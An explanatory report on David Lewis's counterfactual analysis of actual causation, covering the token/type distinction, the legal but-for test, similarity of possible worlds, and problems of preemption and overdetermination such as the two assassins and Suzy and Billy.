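# Token and type causation: Lewis's counterfactual analysis of actual causation and its revisions

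## What is the difference between saying what caused an event and saying what causes events of its kind?

Token causation, also called actual or singular causation, is the relation between one particular event and another that it brings about, as when this spark caused this fire. Type causation relates kinds of event, or variables such as dose and pain, and people report it in general statements like "smoking causes cancer". In 1973 the American philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event causes another when a chain of events links them, each of which would not have occurred without the one before. Much of the later literature consists of attempts to repair or replace this definition of token causation, none of which has won general acceptance. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of causal reasoning, every existing framework has a precise definition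 of type causation, but there is still no universal definition of token causation.

A claim about what causes events of a kind can be true while the corresponding claim about a single event is false, and the reverse is also possible. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) pairs the claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that thirty years of heavy smoking gave a man called David his cancer last year. The first claim is true, but the second may be false, because David may also have breathed asbestos dust for decades and that may have caused his cancer. Conversely, a treatment that saves most of the people who receive it can kill one of them through a rare reaction. The treatment caused that death, but it still generally prevents deaths.

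An event can cause something that events of its kind do not usually cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) retells two examples. In Michael Scriven's, you reach for your cigarettes, knock over a bottle of ink and stain the carpet. In Deborah Rosen's, a golfer's ball hits a tree, rebounds and drops into the hole. The stroke into the tree caused the hole-in-one, though hitting a tree generally makes one less likely. One can reply that hitting a tree at exactly that angle and speed does generally put the ball in the hole, so a general fact still underlies the token claim. That reply may be right, and theories of how type and token claims relate differ on this point. But it does not help someone who knows only the ordinary type claim to work out what caused a particular event.

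The same distinction arises in American courts. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) separate general causation (can this agent cause the disease?) from specific causation (did it cause the disease in this person?). Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, addresses the general question. The studies that Doll, Hill and others published in the 1950s reported an increased risk of lung cancer among smokers, but did not identify which smokers' tumours were caused by smoking.

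Type claims are also hard to interpret. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, listed three things that a sentence of the form "C-events cause E-events" might mean: that some C-event causes some E-event, that every E-event has a C-event among its causes, or that every C-event causes some E-event. For smoking and lung cancer, the second reading is false because non-smokers get lung cancer, and the third is false because most smokers don't. The first is true but too weak, since by that standard reaching for cigarettes causes carpet stains if it has done so once. "Smoking causes cancer" seems to work more loosely, like "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is true although most mosquitoes don't carry it. Lewis thought these puzzles were about how English expresses generality and had little to do with causation, so he confined his analysis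 to particular cases.

### Particular events

Lewis meant "event" in the everyday sense, and his examples include flashes, battles, conversations and kisses. A particular event happens once, at one place and time, whereas a kind of event, such as death by poisoning, can have many instances or none.

An ordinary description can fit more than one possible event, so it is easy to lose track of the particular event in question. Lewis's example is the death of Socrates. If Socrates had fled Athens and been eaten by a lion, there would have been a death of Socrates, but not the one he actually died. A question about what caused his death concerns the actual one. Without some such restriction, nobody would ever count as having caused a death, since every victim would have died eventually. It is harder to say how much an event could have differed and still have been the same event, and Lewis's later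 revisions to his theory raise that question again.

Philosophers also disagree about how finely to divide what happens at a single place and time. Donald Davidson described a metal ball that heats up as it spins on a hotplate. The heating warms the surroundings and the spinning apparently does not, which seems a good reason to count them as two events. Other writers take causes to be facts, and formal theories often take them to be the values of variables, such as one that is 1 if the fire occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The choice matters less than it might appear to, because any of the usual views about what a cause is seems to translate into a view about the values of variables.

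### Counterfactuals and the but-for test

A counterfactual conditional is a sentence about what would have happened if something had gone differently. In *Counterfactuals and Causation*, Collins, Hall and Paul start from an example in which someone strikes a glass and it shatters. If nobody had struck the glass, it would not have shattered, so the shattering depends counterfactually on the blow. Every theory in Lewis's tradition is based on the idea that this dependence is, or is close to, what makes the blow a cause.

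To judge what would have happened without the blow, people imagine a situation in which it is missing, keep as much else the same as they sensibly can, and work out what would have followed. The answer depends on what they keep. A match would light if struck, but it doesn't follow that it would light if struck in a room without oxygen. Everyone who judges the first claim tacitly assumes that the oxygen is still there. Lewis needed a theory of which facts to hold fixed, and the lack of one had long given philosophers a reason to avoid counterfactuals altogether.

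Anglo-American law usually splits causation into two requirements, "cause in fact" and "proximate cause". Proximate cause excludes harms that are too remote, freakish or unforeseeable for the defendant to answer for. Cause in fact concerns token causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant test for it is whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's action. More generally, an event is a but-for cause of an effect if the effect would not have happened without it. The test is appealing because it isolates something people care about, whether the defendant made a difference to the outcome.

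The U.S. Supreme Court's workplace discrimination decision *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) describes the but-for test of causation as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An outcome can have several but-for causes. If a crash happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn, each is a but-for cause, and neither driver can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

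The difference can affect a prison sentence. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the well-known fact that heroin can kill people did not settle what killed Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user who died in 2010 after a binge on several drugs, including heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. A federal statute set a minimum sentence of twenty years where death "results from" the use of the drug that the defendant supplied. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death. Neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it, though one thought his death would then have been much less likely. The trial judge instructed the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage got twenty years. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, because "results from" ordinarily requires a but-for cause, at least where the drug would not have been enough to kill by itself.

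Justice Scalia's opinion explains the ordinary sense with an example from baseball. If the visiting team's first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, everyone who knows the game will agree that the victory resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, it would be surprising to read in the sports pages that the victory resulted from that home run. Scalia granted that the 1–0 victory also resulted from good pitching, the coach's choice of line-up and the league's decision to schedule the game.

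That last concession fits Lewis's project. People often single out one cause as "the" cause, perhaps because it was unusual, because someone could have controlled it, or because they disapprove of it. Lewis had nothing to say about these preferences. He wanted to know what it takes to be *a* cause, one of possibly many, so the league's scheduling committee is as good a candidate as the batter.

### Why philosophers want a definition, and how they test one

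Explanation and blame both rely on token causation. Explaining why a particular bridge fell largely means citing what caused it to fall, and people seldom blame someone for a harm they think that person did not help cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, trace much of the interest in token causation to its connection with moral and legal responsibility. They also report "literally hundreds of papers" that propose or criticise definitions, in fields from law and economics to physics and computer science. Formal theories naturally start from the but-for test. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definitions as based on this common-law test and building on Lewis.

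The medical experts in Burrage's trial lacked facts, whereas a philosopher's case usually supplies all the relevant facts, including what would have happened without a given event, and leaves open only which event caused which. Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, describe the aim of the whole field as guiding judgments about causes where almost everything else is known. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, call their notion retrospective because it looks back over a complete scenario. They contrast it with the prospective question of whether changes in one variable could bring about changes in another.

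Philosophers also use cases to test definitions of causation. If a definition implies one verdict about a short story but nearly everyone who hears the story gives another, the definition's proposer amends it or gives it up. Lewis stated the rule for this method in 1986, in a passage that Collins and colleagues quote. Where common sense gives a firm, uncontroversial answer about a case that is not too far-fetched, "theory had better agree". Where common sense wavers, or where the case is so far-fetched that people may be judging it by a false analogy with familiar ones, we can accept the verdict of the theory that does best on the clear cases.

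Collins and colleagues think the second half of the rule is too generous to someone describing the ordinary concept of a cause. If people waver over a case, a good description of their concept should explain why. An analysis of "bald" that drew the line at 500 hairs would not explain why there are borderline cases. The rule makes better sense for a philosopher who wants a tidier concept for some theoretical purpose. Even that philosopher, they argue, may depart from common verdicts only occasionally and with a reason, since those verdicts are the main guide to finding a useful concept.

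Under this method, one example can favour one definition and the next example its rival, and no rule removes this weakness. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) gives it as a reason why the disagreement has lasted. Judges' decisions offer a partial check. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, judges settle causal puzzles without a philosophical position to defend, and their answers have real consequences for the people involved.

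Lewis made a large simplification in 1973 by assuming that the laws of nature are deterministic. This means that if two possible worlds always obey those laws and are exactly alike up to some time, they cannot differ afterwards. Determinism does not imply that anyone could predict what will happen, so it is compatible with the experts' uncertainty about Banka. This report also assumes deterministic laws until it discusses probabilistic theories of causation.

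### One backup is enough to defeat the test

The but-for test fails in a simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), even though every fact is given and chance plays no part. Two assassins agree that one of them will shoot a dictator at a public appearance. When the dictator appears, both take aim. The first assassin pulls her trigger. The second sees her do it and doesn't fire, and her bullet kills the dictator.

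Almost everyone agrees that her taking aim was a cause of the death. But if she had not taken aim, her partner would have fired and the dictator would still have died, so her action fails the test. His taking aim fails it too, since she would have shot whether or not he stood ready. By the test alone, then, neither assassin's action was a cause of the death. One could object that the partner's bullet would have brought about a different death, as the lion would have done for Socrates. But the two shots might be so alike and so close in time that this objection starts to look evasive. In cases of this pattern, courts hold the person whose act did the harm liable despite the backup, and do not hold the other person liable.

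## How did Lewis define causation by what would have happened otherwise?

Lewis kept the but-for test but applied it to each step in a chain of events leading from the cause to the effect. He offered this analysis as a replacement for the regularity analysis, then the dominant philosophical theory of causation. Both theories go back to a passage by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects like the first are followed by objects like the second. Hume added, "in other words," that if the first object had not existed, the second never would have. This second definition is a different theory, because whether things of one kind always follow things of another kind is a separate question from whether this particular thing would have existed without that one.

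### The regularity analysis

Later versions of Hume's first definition were more careful. Roughly, they took a cause to be any member of a minimal set of actual conditions that are jointly sufficient for the effect, given the laws of nature. Striking a match isn't enough to light it. The striking, the dryness of the match and the oxygen in the room may be enough together, and they stop being enough if you take one away. In the typical version that Lewis wrote out, an event c causes an event e if and only if both occur and there are some true laws L and some true statements of particular fact F such that:

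- L and F together imply that if c occurs, e occurs;
- L and F together do not imply that e occurs; and
- F alone does not imply that if c occurs, e occurs.

The second condition makes c indispensable to the set, and the third ensures that the laws contribute something.

But one event can guarantee another without causing it. Suppose a fall in air pressure makes a barometer drop and then brings on a storm. Given the laws and a working barometer, the drop guarantees that the pressure fell, so the analysis counts the drop as a cause of the pressure fall when it is an effect. If the pressure fall was bound to bring a storm, the drop guarantees the storm too, so the analysis also counts it as a cause of the storm, though it is only an epiphenomenon, a side effect of the pressure fall that caused the storm.

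The regularity analysis also wrongly counts preempted backups as causes. The second assassin took aim, he was resolved to fire unless his partner did, and neither of them would miss. Together these facts guaranteed the dictator's death, and the others would not have guaranteed it without his taking aim, so the analysis counts his taking aim as a cause. Lewis had no proof that the regularity analysis was beyond repair, but he thought its prospects were poor.

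Lewis published his counterfactual analysis of causation and his theory of counterfactuals in the same year, 1973, but the analysis of causation came first. Beebee (2022) showed this from his letters and student papers in *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation*. In 1958, at about seventeen, Lewis proposed in a term paper for an introductory philosophy class that C causes E if "Without C, no E, and with C, E". Lawyers had long used much the same test, known as the but-for test, but he probably didn't know that, because legal textbooks that discussed it invariably raised the problem of duplicate causes and his paper showed no awareness of the problem. His teacher, Jerome Shaffer, pointed it out in his comments, using the example of a book that rests on a table and also hangs by a rope from the ceiling. If either support were removed, the book would stay where it is. Two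 journals rejected a later version of the paper, including *The Journal of Philosophy*, which published the finished analysis eleven years later.

### What makes a counterfactual true

The main thing missing in 1958 was an account of counterfactuals. Nelson Goodman had explained in 1947 why one was hard to get. If nobody strikes a dry match, we want to be able to say that it would have lit if someone had struck it. A natural proposal is to add the striking to the laws of nature and some actual facts, such as the dryness of the match and the presence of oxygen, and see whether it follows that the match lights. But it is also an actual fact that the match did not light. If we include that fact and leave out the dryness, it follows that the match would have been wet if struck. To rule this out, we would have to keep only the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match. That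 condition is itself a counterfactual, so the account is circular.

Lewis and Robert Stalnaker each solved this problem independently. They asked what is true in the possible worlds where someone strikes the match and which otherwise most resemble ours. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, from beginning to end. Lewis notoriously believed that other possible worlds are as real as this one. Most philosophers who use his theory of counterfactuals don't believe this, and the theory doesn't require it.

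The theory does require an ordering of worlds by their overall similarity to the actual world. Lewis put two constraints on this ordering: any two worlds must be comparable, though they may tie, and the actual world must be more similar to itself than any other world is. The counterfactual "if A were the case, C would be the case", written A □→ C, is then true if and only if either

- there are no possible worlds where A is true, or
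- some world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

The first clause only deals with impossible suppositions. The second means that making A true along with C takes less of a departure from actuality than making A true without C. There may be no closest A-world, so the clause can't simply require C to be true in it. If a rod is exactly a metre long, for example, then for any world where it is longer, there may be a closer world where the extra length is half as much.

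The ordering explains some familiar facts about counterfactuals, which Collins and colleagues illustrate with distances between towns. The closest town with a bank may have no hardware store, while the closest town with both a bank and a restaurant, perhaps further away, has one. Similarly, a match that would light if struck would not light if struck without oxygen. As the assassins example shows, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" do not together imply "if A, then C", because the closest world where B is true may not be one where A is true.

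### From dependence to causation

Lewis first defined dependence between groups of propositions. Let P₁, P₂ and so on describe the possible air pressures at a certain moment, and let R₁, R₂ and so on describe the corresponding readings of a barometer. The reading depends counterfactually on the pressure if the counterfactuals P₁ □→ R₁, P₂ □→ R₂ and so on are all true. What people seem to see depends in the same way on what is in front of them. If someone controls an outcome, the outcome depends on what that person does, which depends on the outcome the person wants.

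Counterfactual dependence is not always causal. If the constant in the law of gravitation had been different, the laws of planetary motion would have been different too, but the one does not cause the other. Likewise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates, you would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing two of the letters did not cause you to write the name. Lewis therefore defined causal dependence only between distinct events, which means that they are not the same event, neither is part of the other, and neither implies the other. Writing O(c) for the proposition that c occurs, a distinct event e causally depends on c if and only if two counterfactuals are true:

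- O(c) □→ O(e): if c occurred, e would occur; and
- not-O(c) □→ not-O(e): if c did not occur, e would not occur.

When both events actually occur, the first counterfactual is automatically true, because the closest world where c occurs is the actual one, and e occurs there. Causal dependence then requires only the second counterfactual, which is the but-for test. A causal chain is a finite sequence of actual events, each of which causally depends on the one before, and c is a cause of e if and only if a causal chain leads from c to e. A single step counts as a chain, so every but-for cause is a cause. But when the chain has two or more steps, c can be a cause of e without being a but-for cause.

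Lewis included the chain because he held that causation must be transitive, meaning that if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. Causal dependence is not transitive, and Collins and colleagues' example of the towns shows why. In 1973 Lewis asserted that causation is transitive without arguing for it. He later defended the claim by arguing that historians trace chains of events and conclude, without further argument, that the first event caused the last. They could hardly do anything else, because it is very hard to know what would have happened centuries later if some event had not occurred. Other philosophers have since produced apparent counterexamples to transitivity.

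Lewis added this step, the use of chains, last. In 1961 he was already considering a patient who receives two drugs, the first of which deactivates the second and cures him. The second drug would have cured him without the first, so the cure does not depend on the first. Lewis thought one could legitimately affirm or deny that the first drug caused the cure, depending on what one imagines in its place. Beebee found that in May 1971 he was still telling a correspondent that an effect must depend on its cause, while admitting that this created problems. She dates the idea of using chains to late 1972 or early 1973.

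### Why dependence runs one way

Effects depend on their causes, but Lewis's definition would fail if causes also depended on their effects. He used the barometer to show that they need not. If the pressure had been higher, the reading would have been higher. But Lewis thought it sounded better to say that if the reading had been higher, the barometer would have been wrong than to say that the pressure would have been higher too. A barometer is small and delicate compared with the weather, so a world where it misreads the actual pressure differs less from ours than a world with different weather.

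A regularity theorist has trouble drawing this distinction. Given the laws and the fact that the barometer is accurate, one can infer the reading from the pressure and equally infer the pressure from the reading. Lewis's explanation is that the barometer would still have been accurate if the pressure had been different, but not if the reading had been different. So we may hold the accuracy fixed when we suppose a different pressure, but not when we suppose a different reading. This also explains why the regularity analysis works as well as it does, since the laws and circumstances that link a cause to its effect would often have held even without the cause, and then the inference and the counterfactual agree.

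Some readers will disagree with Lewis about the barometer sentences. He conceded that it sounds fine to say that higher pressure would have been the reason for a higher reading, and that similarity between worlds is vague enough to permit this. He claimed only that counterfactuals have a legitimate interpretation on which dependence runs one way, and that this is the one to use in analyzing causation. It excludes backtracking counterfactuals, in which one reasons from a change in an event to a change in its past.

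Once backtracking is ruled out, effects and epiphenomena no longer look like causes. Suppose again that the fall in pressure was bound to make the barometer drop and bring on the storm. On Lewis's account, if the barometer had not dropped, the pressure would still have fallen without moving the barometer, and the storm would still have come. So neither the fall in pressure nor the storm depends on the barometer. Both would depend on it if backtracking were allowed, because we could then reason that without the barometer's drop the pressure would not have fallen, and so there would have been no storm.

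A simpler solution would be to stipulate that causes must come before their effects. Lewis rejected it because it would not stop an epiphenomenon from counting as a cause, since the barometer does drop before the storm. He also did not want a definition to rule out physical hypotheses on which some causes come later than their effects or at the same time. This mattered to him because around 1970 he was applying his account to time travel, which involves backward causation. The stipulation would also trivialize the theory of some philosophers who hope to explain the direction of time as the direction in which most causation runs. The objection about epiphenomena is the strongest, since it holds even for someone who thinks backward causation is nonsense.

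It is less clear that we can always avoid backtracking. In *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, Maudlin points out that if John Kennedy had still been president in December 1963, he would not have been assassinated that November. When we imagine him as president in December, we suppose that he was never killed, not that he was killed and then resurrected. In 1973, Lewis could have answered that his analysis covered only events, and that Kennedy's not being president is an absence. That answer became harder to give once Lewis amended the theory to let absences be causes and effects.

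### The two assassins

The definition also relies on the rule against backtracking to identify the right assassin as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the first assassin's bullet being in mid-flight as the event between her taking aim and the dictator's death. The bullet would not have been in the air if she had not taken aim. If it had not been in the air, the dictator would have survived, because by then her partner had seen her pull the trigger and decided not to shoot. So there is a two-step chain of dependence from her taking aim to the death, although the death does not depend on her taking aim. There is no such chain from her partner's taking aim, so he is not a cause.

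On Lewis's view, the closest world without the bullet in the air is one where she takes aim and fires as she actually did, but the shot somehow fails to produce a bullet in mid-flight. Her partner still sees her pull the trigger and still holds his fire. Someone might object that without the bullet in the air, she could not have fired, so her partner would have, but this reasons backwards from the bullet to the shot.

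The intermediate event has to come at the right time. If we chose the first movement of her finger on the trigger, the second step would fail, because her partner was still ready at that point and would have fired if her finger had not moved. If we chose the dictator's collapse, the first step would fail, because without her, her partner's bullet would have made the dictator collapse instead. The bullet in mid-flight works because it comes after the partner has given up but before the point where his shot would have led to the same events as hers. Cases like this, in which something cuts off the backup before the effect occurs, are called early preemption. In late preemption, the backup could still produce the effect until the effect happens, so there is no suitable intermediate event and the definition fails.

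Even in a case of early preemption, Lewis's definition works only if there is some moment when the backup can no longer produce the effect but the effect has not yet happened. Maudlin imagines a particle at rest in a world where forces act only over tiny distances. It starts to move when one other particle comes close enough to affect it, and anyone who knows the laws can tell that the collision caused the motion. The collision would still be the cause if hidden devices were monitoring the incoming particle, ready to launch a replacement if it strayed, but never fired. A defender of Lewis will reply that at some point on the particle's path it was too late for any device to react, but there is no such point if there are infinitely many devices, each faster than the last.

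Lewis had dismissed cases like this as too far-fetched for common sense to judge reliably. Maudlin rejects this dismissal because we identify the cause by the same simple reasoning from the laws, however many devices the case involves. He thinks that laws of nature help make both causal claims and counterfactuals true, and that this is why the two usually go together even though neither defines the other.

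People can find the cause without consulting a counterfactual, which does not refute Lewis because how they recognise a cause may differ from what makes it one. The infinite series of devices is a stronger objection because his definition itself seems to give the wrong answer in that case.

### Why the past stays fixed

Everything so far relies on keeping the past as it was when we imagine that an event did not happen. But if the laws are deterministic and hold without exception, any difference in the present requires a difference at every earlier time. Lewis thought it absurd that all of history would have been different if one small thing were different now. He therefore allowed the closest worlds to contain a small miracle, an event that violates the laws of our world but not those of the world where it happens. In these worlds, history matches ours exactly until shortly before the event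 in question, and then a small miracle prevents the event.

The theory needs to explain why matching the past should count for so much more than matching the future. Collins and colleagues describe an objection several philosophers raised in the 1970s. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world with a nuclear war is very different from ours. A world where he presses the button and a wire fails is much more similar to ours, so the theory apparently implies that there would have been no war.

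Lewis replied in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) that we should start from the counterfactuals we accept and look for a similarity ordering that makes them true, rather than rely on our first impressions of similarity. His ordering gives first priority to avoiding big, widespread and varied miracles, and second priority to maximising the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. This answers the Nixon objection, because a failed wire secures only an approximate match. Nixon would still remember pressing the button, and his fingerprint would still be on it. Erasing every such trace would take a big miracle.

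This ordering does not mention past or future. Lewis thought that the difference between them came from a contingent fact about our world, which is that events leave many separate traces. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, tests the idea on a woman called Gretta, who cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. We can imagine the cracking away in two ways:

- In the early-miracle world, everything matches our world until just before 8:00. Then a few extra neurons fire in Gretta's brain and she puts the egg back in the fridge.
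- In the late-miracle world, Gretta never cracks the egg, and a miracle at 8:05 makes everything match our world from then on.

Lewis needs the early-miracle world to be closer. His reason would be that at 8:05 our world contains a cooked egg, Gretta's memory of cracking it and perhaps a neighbour's video of her doing so. The late-miracle world seems to need a very big miracle to create all of these from nothing.

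Elga replies that a tiny miracle is enough. If we take the actual state of the world at 8:05 and run it backwards, the egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell, which seals around it. The laws allow this, but it depends on an extremely precise coordination of molecules. Of all the microscopic arrangements that would look like this cooked egg in this pan, only a minute fraction lead back to an uncooking egg, and almost all the arrangements close to one of those do not. So if we move a few molecules in the pan and run the laws backwards again, the altered molecules knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the vibrations never converge. The egg stays in the pan, cooling and eventually rotting as we go further back in time.

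In this history, viewed forwards in time, a puddle of rotten slime forms in the pan, gradually becomes fresh, warms up, and by 8:05 looks like an egg that Gretta has just cooked, although she never cracked one. Her memory and the neighbour's video have equally bizarre origins. All this is extremely improbable, but it breaks no laws until the tiny miracle at 8:05, after which the world matches ours perfectly. Lewis wrongly assumed that if Gretta had never cracked the egg, traces of the cracking could not exist before the miracle. Elga argues that the same reasoning applies to many ordinary irreversible processes, including milk mixing into coffee and glasses shattering.

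The result threatens Lewis's definition of causation as well as his explanation of time. If the two worlds are equally close, then one of the closest worlds without the cracking has a cooked egg in the pan at 8:05. It is then not true that there would have been no cooked egg without the cracking, so the definition no longer counts the cracking as a cause of the cooked egg, even though it is a plain but-for cause.

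Collins and colleagues call the problem serious but say it should not be overstated, since someone might amend the ordering. The amended ordering could, for example, give weight to a world's overall pattern of entropy, roughly a measure of disorder that increases in irreversible processes. The late-miracle world would then rank poorly, because entropy decreases over time in a large region of its past. *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (Loew 2017) calls David Albert's proposal the most influential account of the asymmetry. Albert adds a law, the "past hypothesis", that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, and holds it fixed when evaluating counterfactuals. This excludes histories like that of the de-rotting egg, but only by relying on a fact about one end of time, whereas Lewis had hoped to get the asymmetry from an ordering that treated both ends alike.

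A philosopher who only wants to define causation could give up that hope and stipulate that we keep the past fixed until just before the event we imagine not happening. Lewis refused to do this because it would make backward causation impossible by definition. The conclusion about the assassins would still hold, because it requires only that the partner would still have held his fire if the bullet had not been in the air.

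## Which cases of duplicate or backup causes does the 1973 definition get wrong?

The chain of dependence leads back to the first assassin only because her partner gave up in time. If he had fired just after her, his bullet would have been on its way when hers struck, and neither shot would have been a cause of the death under the 1973 definition.

Lewis returned to such cases in Postscript E of his *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) and called them cases of redundant causation. Two events c₁ and c₂ are redundant causes of a third event e if:

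- all three events occur;
- e would still have occurred if either c₁ or c₂ had occurred without the other; and
- e would not have occurred if neither had.

There can also be more than two redundant causes. The name "redundant cause" is a little misleading, because an event can be one without being a cause. The second assassin's taking aim, for example, meets all three conditions but did not cause the death.

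In symmetric overdetermination, the candidates have an equal claim to be causes, as when a table and a rope both hold up a book. In preemption, one event causes the effect and the other is only a backup. In 1986 Lewis assumed that all preemption is either early or late, so that something always cuts off the backup process. He changed his mind when he learned of trumping, in which nothing cuts it off.

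### Suzy and Billy

In the standard example of late preemption, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Ned Hall, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suppose that Suzy throws a tenth of a second before Billy, and that they throw equally hard and equally well. Her rock shatters the bottle, and his then flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the shattering. But if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test.

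For a chain to lead from her throw to the shattering, its last step must start from some event without which the bottle would not have shattered. The obvious candidates are the stages of her rock's flight:

- **0.5 seconds.** Her rock is halfway to the bottle, and would not be there if she had not thrown it. But if it had not been there, Billy's rock would still have been in the air and would have shattered the bottle at 1.1 seconds.
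- **0.99 seconds.** Her rock is about to touch the glass. Without it, Billy's rock would again have found the bottle standing.
- **1.0 seconds.** Her rock hits the bottle. Without this impact, Billy's rock would have hit it instead.
- **Just after 1.0 seconds.** The first crack opens. This is part of the shattering, and Lewis defined causal dependence only between distinct events.

Events that don't involve her rock don't supply a chain either. The shattering depends on someone's having put the bottle there, but that doesn't depend on Suzy's throw. Her throw explains why Billy's rock hits nothing, but that happens after the bottle has shattered. Billy's rock would still have shattered the bottle if any one of the events her throw brings about before 1.0 seconds had not occurred, so no chain of dependence runs from her throw to the shattering.

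The definition gives the right answer if we change the story slightly. Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* compares it with a version in which Billy only stands by with his rock, ready to throw if Suzy doesn't. If he gives up when he sees her throw, this is early preemption, and her rock in mid-flight completes the chain just as the assassin's bullet did. Whether Billy throws seems irrelevant to whether Suzy's rock broke the bottle, but the 1973 definition makes the answer depend on it.

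A few philosophers deny that preemption refutes even the simple but-for analysis. A doctoral dissertation, *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), calls the debate about how to respond to preemption premature and defends the simple analysis. Northcott (2018), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, accepts that intuition goes firmly against the simple analysis in some cases, but presents new preemption cases in which experiments show that it does not. The new cases may well show that people's verdicts about preemption vary more than philosophers had assumed. But they don't help the simple analysis with the case of Suzy and Billy, where the verdict is about as firm as any about causation.

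Lewis knew of two other ways to prevent a chain from forming. In one, the cause acts directly on a later effect, with no events in between. In an example from Collins and colleagues, a neuron fires and cuts off a backup signal early, but it makes its target fire by acting across a gap in time, so there is no intermediate event for a chain to pass through. The other way uses infinitely many backups, like Maudlin's monitoring devices. Lewis thought both kinds of case were too far-fetched to test a theory of causation, so he let whichever theory did best on other cases decide them. He called them "spoils to the victor", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher D. M. Armstrong. He couldn't set aside the case of two children throwing rocks in this way, because it isn't far-fetched.

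### The firing squad

Suppose every soldier in a firing squad shoots, all the bullets reach the prisoner's heart at the same instant, and any one of them would have killed him. The death does not depend on any single shot or on any single bullet's flight, so by the 1973 definition no single shot caused it.

Lewis did not regard this as a wrong answer. In *Causation as Influence* (2000) he wrote that it may be unclear whether each event in such a case is a cause or neither is. He ruled out only the verdict that one is a cause and the other isn't, which his definition doesn't imply. So he set symmetric cases aside as poor tests of a theory.

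It would be odd if nothing the soldiers did caused the death, but Lewis pointed out that we can still call the combination of their shots a cause. The combination passes the but-for test only if imagining it absent means removing every shot. If just one soldier had not fired, that exact combination would not have occurred, but the prisoner would still have died. Lewis later said that when we suppose a cause absent, we imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history". Collins and colleagues, who quote this, doubt that anyone can say clearly what it means.

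Other philosophers think that each shot is a cause. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) defends this view, which he calls individualism, against collectivism, the view that only the combination of shots is a cause. He lists some philosophers whose intuitions favour individualism, and others, including J. L. Mackie and Lewis, who found the cases unclear and accepted collectivism for theoretical reasons. This disagreement is some evidence that Lewis was right that there is no firm verdict.

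Schaffer first argues that an event deserves to count as a cause if it plays all the roles for which people use causal claims. Suppose two vandals' rocks hit a window at the same moment and break it. Someone who knows about only one of the rocks can predict that the window will break, and can explain the breakage by citing that rock. If the vandal who threw it had thrown faster, the window would have broken sooner. And if he told a judge that he didn't do it, the judge would be unlikely to accept that defense. Prediction alone isn't enough to show that an event is a cause, because someone who knew only about Billy's throw could also have predicted that the bottle would shatter, even though his throw didn't cause it.

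D. H. Mellor argued that overdetermining events cannot play these roles, because causes must make their effects more probable. If the second rock is already on target, the first does not raise the probability that the window will break. Schaffer replies that the same reasoning would exclude clear cases of preempting causes. A weak but bold vandal might throw first and deter a strong but timid one, who would have been more likely to break the window. The weak vandal's throw lowers the probability that the window will break, but if his rock breaks it, he has caused the breakage.

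The argument from blame is less secure. Louis Loeb found it unclear whether either of two assassins kills the victim when their shots overdetermine the death, but he thought it clear that someone who recalls a name just as a friend whispers it remembers the name. He concluded that we need two concepts, one for each kind of case. Schaffer answers that an unclear verdict about the assassins is compatible with individualism. But it is equally compatible with collectivism, so Schaffer's answer leaves Lewis's reason for setting these cases aside largely intact.

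Such cases need not be rare. Jaegwon Kim held that two rocks could hit a window at once only through conspiracy or coincidence. Schaffer points out that when one big rock breaks a window, either half might have been enough, and it is no coincidence that the two halves arrive together. Mackie had given the similar example of a sledgehammer that flattens a chestnut with far more force than necessary. On the collectivist view, the whole blow flattened the chestnut and neither half of the hammer-head did so by itself. This seems harmless for a hammer but less so for two vandals, because each could then deny having broken the window himself.

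### Would it have been the same shattering?

One could handle both the vandals and Suzy by counting a breaking that happens in a slightly different manner, or at a slightly different time, as a different event. With only one rock, the window would have broken in a slightly different manner. In 1979 Martin Bunzl used this idea to argue that overdetermination is impossible under the actual laws of nature. If he was right, each rock is as necessary for the actual breaking as the match and the oxygen are for a fire. Similarly, without Suzy's throw the bottle would have shattered at 1.1 seconds instead of 1.0. If that would have been a different shattering, the actual one depends on her throw, and her throw passes even the simple but-for test.

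This remedy treats the shattering as a fragile event, one that could not have occurred at another time or in another manner. Lewis accepted the remedy in some cases, such as that of Socrates and the lion. The bottle is harder, because Billy's rock would have shattered it at almost the same time and in almost the same way. We usually say that an event might have been delayed a little, as when someone postpones a seminar talk. Lewis thought it was a double standard to talk like this and then insist, to make Suzy's throw a cause, that the slightest delay would have produced a different event.

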